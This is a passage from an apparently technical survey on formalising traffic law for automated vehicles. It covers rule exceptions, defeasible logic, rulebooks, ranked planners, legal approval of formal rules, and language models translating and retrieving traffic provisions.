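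Manas and Paschke tested the method on two cases. In the first, the base rule requires the car to stop before the stop line at a red light, and the exception lets it cross if a priority vehicle such as an ambulance is behind it. In the second, the car has to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing although its light is green. They tested each case with only two scenarios, one in which the car respected the exception and one in which it did not. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average. Because this may be too slow for use while driving, they suggest checking exceptions only when a priority vehicle or pedestrian is present.

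An exception added with "or" can permit an action but cannot require it. In the red-light example, a car that stays at the stop line and blocks the ambulance still satisfies the base rule, so the whole formula is true. Manas and Paschke count this behaviour as a violation, but their printed formula allows it. A duty to make way would need a second formula. This problem does not arise with the stalled vehicle, because nobody is obliged to pass it.

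### Inferring that an exception applies

An engineer can also describe exceptional situations in an ontology and let a program infer whether the car is in one. Wang, Grabowski and Paschke (2022) argue in *An ontology-based model for handling rule exceptions in traffic scenes* that a system can hardly learn exceptions from statistics alone because it also needs knowledge of the world and of norms. Their model therefore draws conclusions from both perceived data and formalised traffic rules.

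For the stalled vehicle, the inference could run like this:

1. Perception reports a car that has not moved for 40 seconds and has its hazard lights on. There is no traffic light or queue in front of it.
2. The ontology defines a stationary vehicle with hazard lights and no traffic-related reason to stop as broken down.
3. A broken-down vehicle is a kind of obstacle, and an obstacle that leaves too little room to pass blocks the lane.
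4. If the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear, the exception to the solid-line rule applies.

A fallen tree is also an obstacle, so the same exception covers it without a new formula. A car waiting at a red light is not broken down, so the exception does not apply to it. If the program misclassified the waiting car as broken down, the automated vehicle might overtake a queue on the wrong side of the road. Engineers can trace such an error to the fact or definition that caused it, which is much harder with a neural network.

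The first three steps describe the situation, but the fourth is a legal claim that someone has to enter. Wang and colleagues expect vehicles to apply some rules that current traffic regulations do not state explicitly. An ontology can be used to establish that the conditions of such a rule hold, but not that the rule is law.

### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible logic leaves the base rule unchanged, adds the exception as a separate rule and records which of them is stronger. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues combined it with deontic logic and applied it to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. They also contributed a paper on formalising traffic rules to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). In this kind of logic, the stalled vehicle could lead to three rules:

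- r1: if there is a solid line, crossing is forbidden;
- r2: if the lane is blocked, crossing is permitted;
- r3: if a vehicle is approaching in the other lane, crossing is forbidden.

The engineer also states that r2 is stronger than r1, and r3 stronger than r2. A program first determines which rules apply. If the lane is blocked and there is no oncoming traffic, r1 and r2 both apply but contradict each other. The stronger rule, r2, takes precedence, so the car may cross. When an oncoming vehicle appears, r3 overrides r2 and forbids crossing until the vehicle has passed.

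If the engineer forgets to rank r1 and r2, standard defeasible logic doesn't establish whether crossing is forbidden or permitted. That doesn't help a planner, but a reviewer can see from it that someone still has to make a legal decision. Some of these rankings come from the law itself, since a specific rule normally takes precedence over a general one.

Manas and Paschke object that the Queensland work covers only explicit norms, those in laws, signs and markings, and omits those drivers learn from experience and local habit. This restriction seems more like an advantage for a legal formalisation. The belief that drivers may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down car could itself be a local habit, and an engineer who has to name the source of r2 would notice if it were.

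### Rulebooks

Defeasible logic gives a yes or no for each action, which is not enough when every available action breaks some rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this situation. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, Aptiv's self-driving car subsidiary, and used the method in nuTonomy's vehicles.

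In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns a number to a possible course of events. The number is zero if the car complies and grows with the violation, much like negative robustness. Censi and colleagues advise designers to think mainly about what the car should do once it has to break the rule. If a speed rule returns 1 for any speed above 45 km/h, slowing down a little does not improve a speeding car's score. They suggest measuring how long the car is above the limit, and possibly multiplying this by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

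The rulebook also contains a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

Censi and colleagues apply this definition to a car with an obstacle in its lane. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or longer path. Not being blocked has the highest priority. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come next and are not ranked against each other. Taking a short path comes last. Stopping is therefore the worst choice, and the shorter path across the boundary is better than the longer one. The rulebook does not rank squeezing past within the lane against taking the shorter path across the boundary, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps,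 so the implementation may choose either.

Ranking one rule above the other resolves a conflict between clearance and lane keeping. The nuTonomy team tried both orders in the planner for its research car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance had priority, and stayed in the lane but passed too close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping did.

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and an engineer who wrote exceptions by hand would have to check each pair for conflicts. A ranking of a dozen groups settles most of them at once.

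A ranking has the drawback of applying in every situation. If not being blocked ranks above staying in the lane, the car may cross the line to pass a stalled vehicle, but also to pass a queue at a red light. The definition of "blocked" has to exclude queues, so a rulebook still needs the kind of distinction an ontology provides. When the law changes, engineers can add a rule at the bottom of the order without reversing any existing comparison, but a new duty that belongs higher up can change which trajectory the car chooses in situations they have already tested.

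### Planning with a complete ranking

If every rule has its own rank, the comparison becomes lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. A lower-ranked rule matters only if the trajectories tie on every rule above it. Halder and colleagues use this order in their 2026 planner and explain it with the example of a broken-down vehicle. The table shows two of their example trajectories, with larger numbers for worse violations. The weights in the last row are illustrative.

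| Rule, in order of priority | Pass and return to the lane | Stay in the lane behind the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Make progress | 1 | 5 |
| Stay in the lane | 1 | 0 |
| **Lexicographic order** | **better** | worse |
| **Weighted sum (weights 100, 2 and 10)** | 12, worse | **10, better** |

Neither trajectory causes a collision, so progress decides the lexicographic comparison and the car passes. With a weighted sum, the car multiplies each violation by a weight and chooses the trajectory with the lower total, which here means waiting. If the engineer raises the weight for progress from 2 to 3, the totals become 13 for passing and 15 for waiting, and the car crosses the line. An engineer who only wants a brisker driving style could thus unknowingly change how the car treats solid lines.

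A strict lexicographic order has the opposite weakness: a negligible difference in a high-ranked rule can outweigh a huge difference in a lower-ranked one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, an option that violates the higher-ranked rule by 3.005 is preferred to one that violates it by 3.006, even though the first violates the next rule by 100 and the second by only 2. They therefore sort violations into intervals and treat values in the same interval as equal. They argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be practically equivalent, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. Only full compliance counts as zero. The law does not specify these intervals, so engineers make another legal judgement when they set them.

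The planner then combines the interval numbers into a single score by giving each rule its own group of binary digits. In the example, this gives weights of 32 for collisions, 4 for progress and 1 for leaving the lane. A single step of progress always outweighs the lane violation, which can be at most 3. A collision outweighs the worst possible combined score of 27 on the other two rules. Passing scores 5 and waiting scores 20. The method is still a weighted sum, but the weights follow from the ranking and the number of intervals, so nobody has to tune them to enforce the ranking.

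To find a trajectory with a low score, the planner generates random steering and acceleration sequences, simulates the next three seconds for each, and concentrates its next samples around the better ones. It repeats this 20 times and returns the best trajectory it has found.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules in CommonRoad, a public benchmark of traffic scenarios. In one scenario, the car had to turn left at a busy intersection with an ambulance behind it. The car moved aside for the ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. They also compared the planner in 1,750 scenarios with the usual method, which optimises one rule after another and forbids any later step from worsening an earlier result. The usual method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, both methods found almost equally good trajectories,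 but the usual method took 4.9 seconds on average and the new planner 0.38 seconds.

This is a large improvement, but 0.38 seconds on a workstation processor is almost twice the planner's 0.2-second time step, so the car could not replan at every step. The tests also assumed that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and there have been no real-world trials yet.

The ranking of the rules is less settled than the algorithm. The same paper contains two reasonable rankings that seem to give opposite results when a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. In the paper's example of this case, making progress ranks above staying in the lane, so the car passes the vehicle. In its list of 12 rules, staying in the lane ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last, while the rule on traffic flow does not apply behind a slow vehicle. A car using that list would presumably wait behind the broken-down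 vehicle.

### Tolerated violations

These methods let a car break a rule only if an exception applies or a more important rule requires it. Some researchers suggest that automated vehicles should also routinely commit small violations, as people do, for reasons that Manas and colleagues summarise. Drivers often exceed speed limits slightly without legal consequences, and a formalisation by McLachlan and colleagues includes a 5% tolerance to match how the police enforce limits. A car that follows every rule strictly may disrupt traffic, and aggressive drivers may take advantage of it. A car that never edges forward at a four-way stop could wait forever, because people expect some assertiveness.

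The argument against building tolerances into software is that engineers have no authority to grant exceptions. Even if the police ignore a driver doing 52 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the limit is still 50. A software tolerance also has a different effect from leniency towards human drivers, whose speeds vary. A fleet with a 5% tolerance could drive at 52.5 km/h wherever traffic allows, which in practice raises the limit. Tesla had to remove its rolling stop, a tolerated violation of this kind, although it knew of no collisions.

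The reply seems right for rules that set a clear number or duty, such as speed limits and stop signs. The argument from traffic flow would need evidence of how much a compliant car delays others, and Manas and colleagues cite no measurements. The StVO's rule against driving too slowly does not support that argument either, because it allows slow driving for a good reason, and a speed limit is surely one.

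The dispute is less clear for vague duties. It takes interpretation to decide how far a car may edge into an intersection before it substantially hinders someone, so a developer who allows some movement is not necessarily granting an exception. Manas and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues that derives such thresholds from human driving data, for instance how far a car can drift sideways during a lane change before it interferes with others. A lawyer should check these thresholds, like any others taken from recordings.

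If a developer allows deviations, the monitor should still use the legal limit so that every deviation appears in the record. Manas and colleagues give the example of an entry recording that the car exceeded the lane boundary by 0.2 m to avoid an obstacle. An authority could use such records to decide whether the rule needs an exception.

### Who may set the order

Censi and colleagues also want to limit the role of engineers. They consider only the top priority, human safety, to be settled. Other important priorities, especially those concerning safety and liability, should come from national or global regulation after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then decide the rest.

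In one experiment, the ranking of collision rules determines which vehicle the car hits. The planner is led to believe that two vehicles have suddenly appeared 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both driving slowly towards it. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where the longer path lets it brake more before the impact. If avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault takes priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. This priority reduces liability but makes the crash more severe, and a company should not make that choice alone.

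Manas and colleagues describe necessity as a defence for drivers who break a rule to prevent greater harm. In Germany, section 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz) requires a present danger that the person cannot avert in any other way, and the protected interest must substantially outweigh the one harmed. A driver who swerves across a solid line to avoid hitting a child would probably meet this test. Crossing the line to pass a stalled vehicle usually only avoids a delay, which is hardly a danger, although waiting may be dangerous if the vehicle has stopped just behind a blind bend. A rulebook can allow both manoeuvres by ranking another rule above the ban on crossing the line, but necessity probably covers only the swerve.

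Since 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) has required vehicles with an autonomous driving function to put themselves into a minimal-risk state if they could continue only by violating traffic law. The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who decides whether to approve one of them. The same section requires the accident-avoidance system to give the highest priority to protecting human life.

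Halder and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which a control instance, such as a human operator or an automated verification system, should first approve any planned violation. If approval is not given, the car should perform a fail-safe manoeuvre. Automated verification would not be enough for autonomous vehicles in Germany, because the law leaves the decision to a person. That person can also be wrong, like the assistant in Michigan who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Engineers may still rank progress above lane keeping so that the planner finds a way past the stalled vehicle, but the car must wait for the supervisor's approval before crossing the line.

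## Using language models to translate and retrieve traffic law

Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it, could do some of the manual work of formalising traffic law. Developers can use one to translate a provision into logic once, so that people can check the formula before any car relies on it. A model can also retrieve the provisions that apply to a particular scene, in some systems while the car is driving. Retrieval uses the original wording, so nobody has to formalise the whole traffic code first, but a car may then act on an interpretation of the law that no person has checked.

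### Translating a rule in four stages

TR2MTL (2024), an early translation system, prompted a language model to translate traffic rules step by step into metric temporal logic, the logic used in the Munich papers. People stayed involved in the process. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) say it was highly accurate on a curated set of rules. They try to translate without human help, and they translate into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and "if … then" rules.

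A single prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. Semantic roles: the model lists who acts, what they do and how, under which conditions, and whether the rule obliges, forbids or permits it. It adds any exceptions and the unstated facts that a reader needs.
2. Scene completion: it describes the traffic situation in ordinary language.
3. Logical mapping: it turns the description into predicates, if possible from a list of 60 existing ones.
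4. Output: it prints the original rule, the roles, the scene, the Prolog code and a short explanation in a fixed format.

One of their examples is the rule that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. With shortened variable names, the resulting clause is:

```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
    driving_on(D, L1),
    driving_on(V, L1),
    adjacent(L1, L2),
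    oncoming_lane(L2, L1),
    separated_by_line(L1, M, L2),
    solid_white(M),
    do_by(overtake(D, V), use_lane(D, L2)).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". Driver D may not overtake vehicle V if both are driving in lane L1, a solid white marking M separates L1 from the oncoming lane L2, and D would use L2 to overtake.

The human assessors gave this translation their top rating, but it has two weaknesses. First, its opening line forbids overtaking as such and doesn't mention the oncoming lane. If a planner compares overtaking within the lane with overtaking across the line and enters both as facts, the clause forbids both. According to another rule in the same test, German courts allow drivers to overtake if they stay off the line. Second, the clause stops applying once the car has moved into the oncoming lane, because the car is no longer driving in L1. Zin and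 colleagues acknowledge the general problem that Prolog has no built-in temporal operators.

The list of unstated facts contains an error too. The model wrote that a solid white line separates opposing traffic, although other rules in the test concern solid lines between lanes in the same direction or at the edge of the road. The error is harmless here because the clause checks separately for an oncoming lane. A reviewer can also find it easily because the prompt has the model list its assumptions.

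### Twenty rules about one road marking

The test used 20 rules from German court decisions on Sign 295, the solid white line. People had already reduced each decision to one sentence and translated it into English, so the model did not have to find the rule in a judgment. Zin and colleagues compared their prompt with two simpler ones, which contained 19 worked examples instead of the four stages. One used the rules in ordinary English and the other in a simplified English close to logic. All three prompts ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

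Assessors checked by hand whether each program ran and kept the meaning of the rule. They accepted 15 of the 20 translations from the four-stage prompt (75%), 12 from ordinary English (60%) and 11 from simplified English (55%). The lead is too small to show that the four stages help. Results from the four-stage and ordinary-English prompts differed on only five rules. The four-stage prompt got four of these right, and the ordinary-English prompt got one. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time.

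The five failures of the four-stage prompt are more informative:

| Rule that the four-stage prompt got wrong | Ordinary English | Simplified English |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line | wrong | wrong |
| Do not stop if this obstructs others or leaves less than 3 m to the line | wrong | correct |
| Crossing the line does not violate the overtaking ban in section 5 StVO | wrong | wrong |
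| Do not cross a solid line at the left edge to park on the verge | correct | correct |
| A pedestrian may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane | wrong | wrong |

None of the methods expressed that the narrow lane is the reason for the ban in the first rule. The third and fifth rules do not fit well into a scheme of obligations, prohibitions and permissions because they do not prescribe what a driver should do. One concerns which prohibition a driver has violated, and the other what a pedestrian may expect.

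The 3 m rule is the most worrying failure because it contains a number and a simple "or", which a machine should handle well. The parking rule also matters because it limits a separate rule in the test that allows drivers to cross a solid line at the edge of the road. The model translated each rule on its own, so the test does not show whether the 20 clauses work together. Zin and colleagues report that the generated code did not consistently rank conflicting rules.

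A translation could also count as correct without being ready for use. One rule requires a "sufficient" distance from other road users, and another allows crossing the line only "in exceptional cases". A faithful translation keeps both phrases as undefined predicates. The model tended to write conditions such as "safe_distance" without a figure, so people still have to do the concretisation, which is the most legally demanding step of the manual method.

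GPT-4.1 is no longer a recent model, and the paper dates from the 2025 *International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal Representations* (NLL2FR). Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they still could not find the right distance in a sentence that doesn't state one.

### Errors that a syntax check misses

A program can check some translations. In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used the open model Llama 3.3 to translate the junction rules of the UK Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted form of English that converts to Prolog. If the converter finds a syntax error, the system sends the error message back to the model for another attempt.

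Three reviewers with experience in logic programming judged the translations of four rules. By majority, they found three translations faithful to the source, but only one correct in its final form. The model corrected neither of the two syntax errors the converter had reported. Dal Pont and colleagues intend legal and transport specialists to review each rule before it enters the database, but did not carry out that step.

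Their worked example of a traffic-light rule contains a mistake that no syntax check would catch. The Highway Code requires drivers to stop at the line unless the light is green. On amber, they may go on if they have already crossed the line or are so close that stopping might cause a collision. The model produced two separate rules:

- the car must stop if the light is not green;
- the car can go on if the light is amber and one of the two conditions holds.

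Amber is not green, so the translated rules both require a car just short of the line to stop and permit it to continue. To resolve this conflict, the translation must rank the rules, as defeasible logic does.

Sartor and colleagues, in the NLL2FR proceedings, had several models turn the same provision into an ontology, with an expert involved. In one output from a Llama model, a vehicle is in the "compliant" class only if it must stop behind the line and the light is not green. This excludes a car that drives through on green, and the definition omits whether a car facing a red light stopped. Testing the rule on a few simple scenes would expose both errors, and both teams include such tests in their designs.

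### Retrieving law by similarity

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the law in its original wording and searches it for each scene. Its collection for Boston contains parts of the city's traffic rules, Massachusetts law and the state driver's manual, along with twelve court cases and ten unwritten driving norms.

GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, first describes what the cameras show and writes a search query. The system converts the query and the documents into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It selects the paragraphs closest to the query, and from those the five closest sentences. GPT-4o then picks the rules that apply, separates binding law from safety advice and assesses each action the car could take. An action is non-compliant if it breaks a binding rule, and compliant but unsafe if it only ignores advice.

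Cai and colleagues tested the system on 30 written scenarios with 76 possible actions. GPT-4o assessed 82% of the actions correctly without the documents and 100% with them. Without the documents, for example, it failed to account for the Massachusetts rule that allows a left turn on red from one one-way street into another.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution. The researchers looked for difficult situations in Boston's regulations and the driver's manual, the same kinds of source that the system searches, so the answers were likely to be there. At least one of the expected answers also looks wrong. At a T-junction without signs, the manual advises drivers on the through road to make sure that others yield, even though the through drivers have the right of way. The system classed driving on at constant speed as non-compliant, and this counted as correct. By the paper's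 definitions, ignoring such advice is unsafe but not illegal.

The researchers also tested the system on 35 real scenes that they chose and labelled themselves from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. It got 32 right. To show that the system adapts to other countries, they replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, and it correctly rejected a right turn on red. This is weak evidence because traffic in Singapore keeps left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic and is equivalent to a left turn in Boston.

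In a road test on a university campus in Los Angeles, a human drove while the system ran without controlling the car. An assessment took 2 seconds on average with a full explanation and 0.67 seconds with only the verdict and rule numbers. At 50 km/h, a car covers 28 m and 9 m in these times, respectively. Cai and colleagues consider one decision per second sufficient for choosing manoeuvres, a rate that only the short version achieves. Manas and colleagues describe the approach as experimental.

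### Retrieving law by scene

Searching by similarity can return text that resembles the scene but does not govern it. In a work zone, Jian and colleagues note, a search may return general speed limits instead of the duties specific to that zone. They therefore describe scenes and laws with the same fixed vocabulary, a tree of 227 nodes based on three international standards. One branch runs from "road" through "intersection" to "T-intersection".

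Their collection consists of four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard, which they split into 310 provisions that each describe one kind of scene. The language model Qwen3-8B answers 70,370 yes-or-no questions, one for each pair of provision and node, about whether the provision concerns the node's feature. Each node has its own prompt, a sequence of 20 numerical vectors that precedes the question. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only these vectors until the answers match labels assigned by people.

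Retrieval then compares the set K of tags on a provision with the set Q of tags that describe the scene, including all broader categories. The provision applies when every tag in K is also in Q (K ⊆ Q). For example, a provision tagged "urban road" and "work zone" applies to any scene with both tags.

Jian and colleagues tested how well the method assigns tags to provisions not seen in training. Precision is the share of assigned tags that are correct, and recall is the share of correct tags that the method finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The values are averages, so F1 cannot be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

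| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without extra information | 0.193 | 0.956 | 0.304 |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 0.873 | 0.390 | 0.441 |
| Model with text retrieved from a standard on scenarios | 0.397 | 0.925 | 0.513 |
| Written definition for each node | 0.715 | 0.918 | 0.764 |
| Learned prompt for each node | 0.763 | 0.953 | 0.804 |

The learned prompts beat the best baseline, the model with retrieved text, by 29.1 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from giving each node its own information, since written definitions already reach 0.764. The definitions need over 17 times as many input tokens (the word fragments a model processes), but a lawyer can read and correct them, unlike the learned prompts, which are lists of numbers. For a system that needs approval, this may justify a score four points lower.

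An extra tag can prevent the car from retrieving a provision that applies. If the model adds "night" to the work-zone provision by mistake, for example, the car will not retrieve it during the day. A missing tag has the opposite effect. If the model leaves out "work zone", the car will apply the provision on every urban road. With a precision of 0.763, about a quarter of the assigned tags are wrong, and each could hide a provision unless someone corrects it.

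### Derived requirements and their scores

The second half of the method turns the retrieved provisions into instructions for the car. Qwen3-8B goes through the provisions one by one and classifies the conduct they describe as mandatory or prohibited. The procedure has no separate category for permissions and does not give an exception priority over the rule it limits.

Jian and colleagues applied the method to OnSite, a Chinese dataset of 5,897 traffic scenarios. They divided these into 104,608 short segments, which contained only 896 different combinations of tags. For each combination, they worked out the requirements by hand and compared the model's text with their own. The tags came with the scenes, so the test did not include perception errors.

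The main score measures how many single words the two texts share. The method scored 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, against 0.364 and 0.390 for the best baselines. The paper reports these gains as 36.9% and 38.2%, but they are percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled. For pairs of adjacent words, the method scored 0.592 and 0.675. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, it scored 0.590 and 0.695.

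None of these scores establishes that a requirement is legally correct. Suppose the reference answer is "leave at least 1.5 m when overtaking cyclists":

| Derived requirement | Legally correct? | Shared words (F1) | Shared word pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave at least 1.0 m when overtaking cyclists | no | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| give bicycles a gap of 1.5 m or more when passing | yes | 0.32 | 0.12 |

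The unlawful requirement scores much higher, and its 0.88 exceeds the method's average. BERTScore handles paraphrases better, but it can also give a high score to two sentences that differ only in a number or a "not". The comparison probably favours retrieval too, because the reference answers derive from the provisions, and a method that copies their wording will match more words. Given the large improvement, the method probably finds the relevant law more often, but this does not mean that 73% of its mandatory requirements are right. Lawyers would have to judge each requirement as correct, wrong or incomplete to establish that share. Experts did verify the violations reported by an onboard monitor built with the method, which is a more direct check but covers only the situations in that field test.

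### Fast updates and wrong rules

The strongest argument for retrieval is that it can quickly follow a change in the law. When Germany specified the gap for overtaking cyclists in April 2020, a developer could have replaced the old paragraph in a retrieval system on the day the amendment took effect. In the method of Jian and colleagues, a new provision requires 227 yes-or-no answers and no retraining, as long as the tree contains all the features the provision mentions. A provision on a new type of vehicle would need a new node with its own prompt and labelled examples. The collection must also record when each version of a provision applies, or the car may follow an amendment too early.

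Quick updates can also spread mistakes quickly. Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a provision, because the answer can refer to an actual text, but the model can still misread the text or miss part of the law. The search by Cai and colleagues passes on only five sentences. In section 5(4) of the StVO, the distances and the exception at junctions are in different sentences, so a search could return one without the other.

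Preserving the structure of the law would help with this. *Driving Smarter* describes a parser from Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt (THI) that uses fixed text patterns to split the StVO into its paragraphs and sentences and record their cross-references. A program could use the parsed text to fetch an exception together with its rule and to reject a citation to a paragraph that does not exist.

The Ingolstadt project also examines whether language models can pass the German driving theory exam and cite the relevant law. Passing would be weak evidence of how well a model drives. In a supplementary test by Jian and colleagues, their model recalled lawful behaviour well when the questions resembled exam questions, but without retrieved law it scored only 0.234 for mandatory and 0.152 for prohibited behaviour in the OnSite scenes.

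Developers can have both fast updates and human review by retrieving the law before the drive. A lawyer who spent 15 minutes on each of the 896 tag combinations could check all of them in 224 hours, or about six working weeks. After an amendment, only the combinations that retrieve the changed provision would need another check. Other roads will produce combinations that OnSite does not contain, and the car would need a cautious default for these until someone reviews them.

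## How a formalised rule is approved and kept current

A formalised rule combines several decisions, any of which can be wrong on its own. For example, the formula for the following distance may correctly describe how two cars brake but assume a reaction time that no court would accept for a human driver. A reviewer therefore has to check each decision separately. There seems to be no standard form for approving such rules, but the weaknesses of published formulas suggest what an approval should cover.

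### What a reviewer accepts

An approval record for the gap to cyclists in German towns could look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal source | StVO section 5(4), in the version in force since 28 April 2020 |
| Interpretation | The gap runs from the car's mirror to the end of the handlebar. Overtaking lasts from the moment the car's front draws level with the rear wheel until its rear has passed the front wheel. |
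| Formula | G( overtaking_cyclist ∧ built_up ∧ ¬junction_exception ⇒ gap − d ≥ 0 ) |
| Parameter | d = 1.5 m |
| Place | Public roads in Germany |
| Dates | Valid from 28 April 2020, no end date yet |
| Permitted use | Judging recorded drives |

A reviewer could accept most of this record and reject one entry. For example, the Düsseldorf ruling of 2003 is a reason to measure the gap from the edge of the space in which the cyclist sways. Measuring it that way would change the interpretation and the definition of "gap", but not the 1.5 m.

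The parameter should contain only the legal threshold. If the law requires a gap of 1.5 m and a car measures gaps with an error of up to 10 cm, its planner should aim for at least 1.6 m, but the parameter should remain 1.5 m. If an engineer stores 1.6 m instead, later reviewers will find it hard to tell how much of it is the legal requirement and how much allows for measurement error.

The permitted use matters because a formula can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another. If a monitor applies the Munich rule on unnecessary braking to a car that braked for a deer, it produces a false report, which a person can dismiss. A shield that enforced the same rule could stop the car from braking hard enough. A formula that measures overtaking by lengthwise overlap gives correct yes-or-no verdicts but misleading robustness values, so a reviewer could approve it for a monitor that uses only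 the verdicts and reject it as a training loss.

### Provenance and versions

Reviewers also need to trace each part of a formula back to its source. Zin and colleagues regard the output of their four-stage prompt as an audit trail that shows how the model arrived at each part. The trail has a gap where the model invents predicates that are not on its list. For future work, they propose that a language model look for similar predicates and a person check the result.

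Such a check can prevent missed violations. Suppose one rule uses "driving_on", another uses "travelling_on" for the same thing, and the car's perception software supplies only "driving_on". The second rule would then never apply, so a monitor would never report a violation of it.

Each version of a rule needs a record of when it was the law and when the developer's cars used it. An investigator who examines a drive from 27 April 2020, even years later, has to apply the version without the 1.5 m minimum passing distance. The dates of use show whether a car was still driving with an outdated rule. Predicates shared between rules need versions too, because a new definition of "in front of" changes every rule that contains it.

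### Legal review and test scenes

Lawyers can review the wording of a concretised rule without special training, but few can read temporal logic. Some researchers have tried to make formal rules easier to review by using diagrams. Manas and colleagues describe a method by McLachlan and colleagues that rewrites legal text as structured English, then as Boolean logic, and draws the result as "Lawmaps" for engineers and legal experts to check. *Formalizing multimodal knowldge in Traffic Sequence Charts* (Grundt, 2024), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), presents a language that represents traffic manoeuvres as a sequence of pictures with an exact formal meaning. A lawyer would probably spot a missing situation more easily in such a chart than in a formula, but might still overlook a wrong number.

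Test scenes catch a different kind of mistake. A lawyer decides for each scene whether the driver broke the rule, and a program then compares these verdicts with those of the formula. For the gap to cyclists, a small set could include:

| Scene | Smallest gap | Lawyer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a cyclist in a town | 1.4 m | violation |
| Overtaking a cyclist in a town | 1.6 m | minimum kept |
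| Overtaking a cyclist on a country road | 1.6 m | violation |
| Pulling away past a cyclist who stopped beside the waiting car at a junction | 1.2 m | minimum does not apply, but the gap must still be "sufficient" |

The country road scene shows whether a formula wrongly applies the 1.5 m everywhere, and the junction scene shows whether it omits the exception. In a harder scene, a car would pass the sign at the edge of town halfway through the manoeuvre. A formula with G switches from 1.5 m to 2 m at that instant, and a lawyer would have to decide whether this is right. The lawyer should label the scenes before seeing the formula, because otherwise the same misreading could affect both the labels and the formula.

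Court decisions are a natural source of test scenes because a judgment contains both the facts and the verdict. An engineer could turn each of the 20 solid-line rules in Zin and colleagues' test back into a scene that a formula has to classify correctly. However, judgments rarely contain a trajectory, and the distances in them are often witnesses' estimates. They can also become outdated. A German judgment from before 2020 may still help to decide where to measure the gap, but its verdict on a particular distance may no longer hold.

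Little has been published so far on checking whether a digital rule means the same as the law. Zin and colleagues cite engineering surveys that call for expert review and checks of semantic correctness, but in their own test the assessors compared each translation with a one-sentence summary of a decision rather than the decision itself.

### Consistency between rules

Rules that pass all these checks individually can still be impossible to obey together. Consider a country road with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a solid centre line, and three simplified rules:

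- leave at least 2 m when overtaking a cyclist;
- do not cross the solid line;
- do not drive more than 54 km/h below the limit.

The last figure is the threshold from the Munich motorway rules, applied here without exceptions. The lane is 3.5 m wide, the car is 2 m wide including its mirrors, and the handlebar of a cyclist riding at 20 km/h reaches 1.1 m into the lane. If the car stays in its lane, it can leave at most 0.4 m between itself and the handlebar.

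The car can obey any two of these rules, but not all three. It breaks only the speed rule if it stays behind the cyclist, only the line rule if it crosses the line, and only the passing-distance rule if it squeezes past. An engineer who checked the rules in pairs would therefore find no conflict. A full rulebook of about 200 rules contains about 1.3 million groups of three, too many to check by hand.

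A constraint solver can check whether formalised rules conflict. The engineer enters the rules, the road geometry and the car's physical limits as inequalities, and the solver searches for a scene in which no possible trajectory satisfies every applicable rule. If it finds one, a person has to work out why. The formula may be wrong, for example because the engineer left out the exception in section 3(2) of the StVO that allows slow driving for a good reason. In other cases, the law itself may contain the conflict, and the rules then need a priority order.

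The solver can only find conflicts in scenes that the predicates can describe, and it cannot detect an incorrect rule. For example, a rule set with a minimum gap to cyclists of 1.0 m would be slightly easier to satisfy than the correct one, and therefore less likely to produce a conflict.

### Whether the rule makes a difference

A correct rule may still have no effect on the model that engineers train with it. Grundt, Rakow and colleagues at DLR drew on their experience in KI Wissen to develop a test for this, described in *What does AI need to know to drive* (2025). They call a piece of knowledge relevant if a model needs it to meet a given requirement. Their procedure runs the trained model through simulated scenarios and indicates whether the knowledge was valid and completely formalised, whether the model takes it into account, and whether it is relevant.

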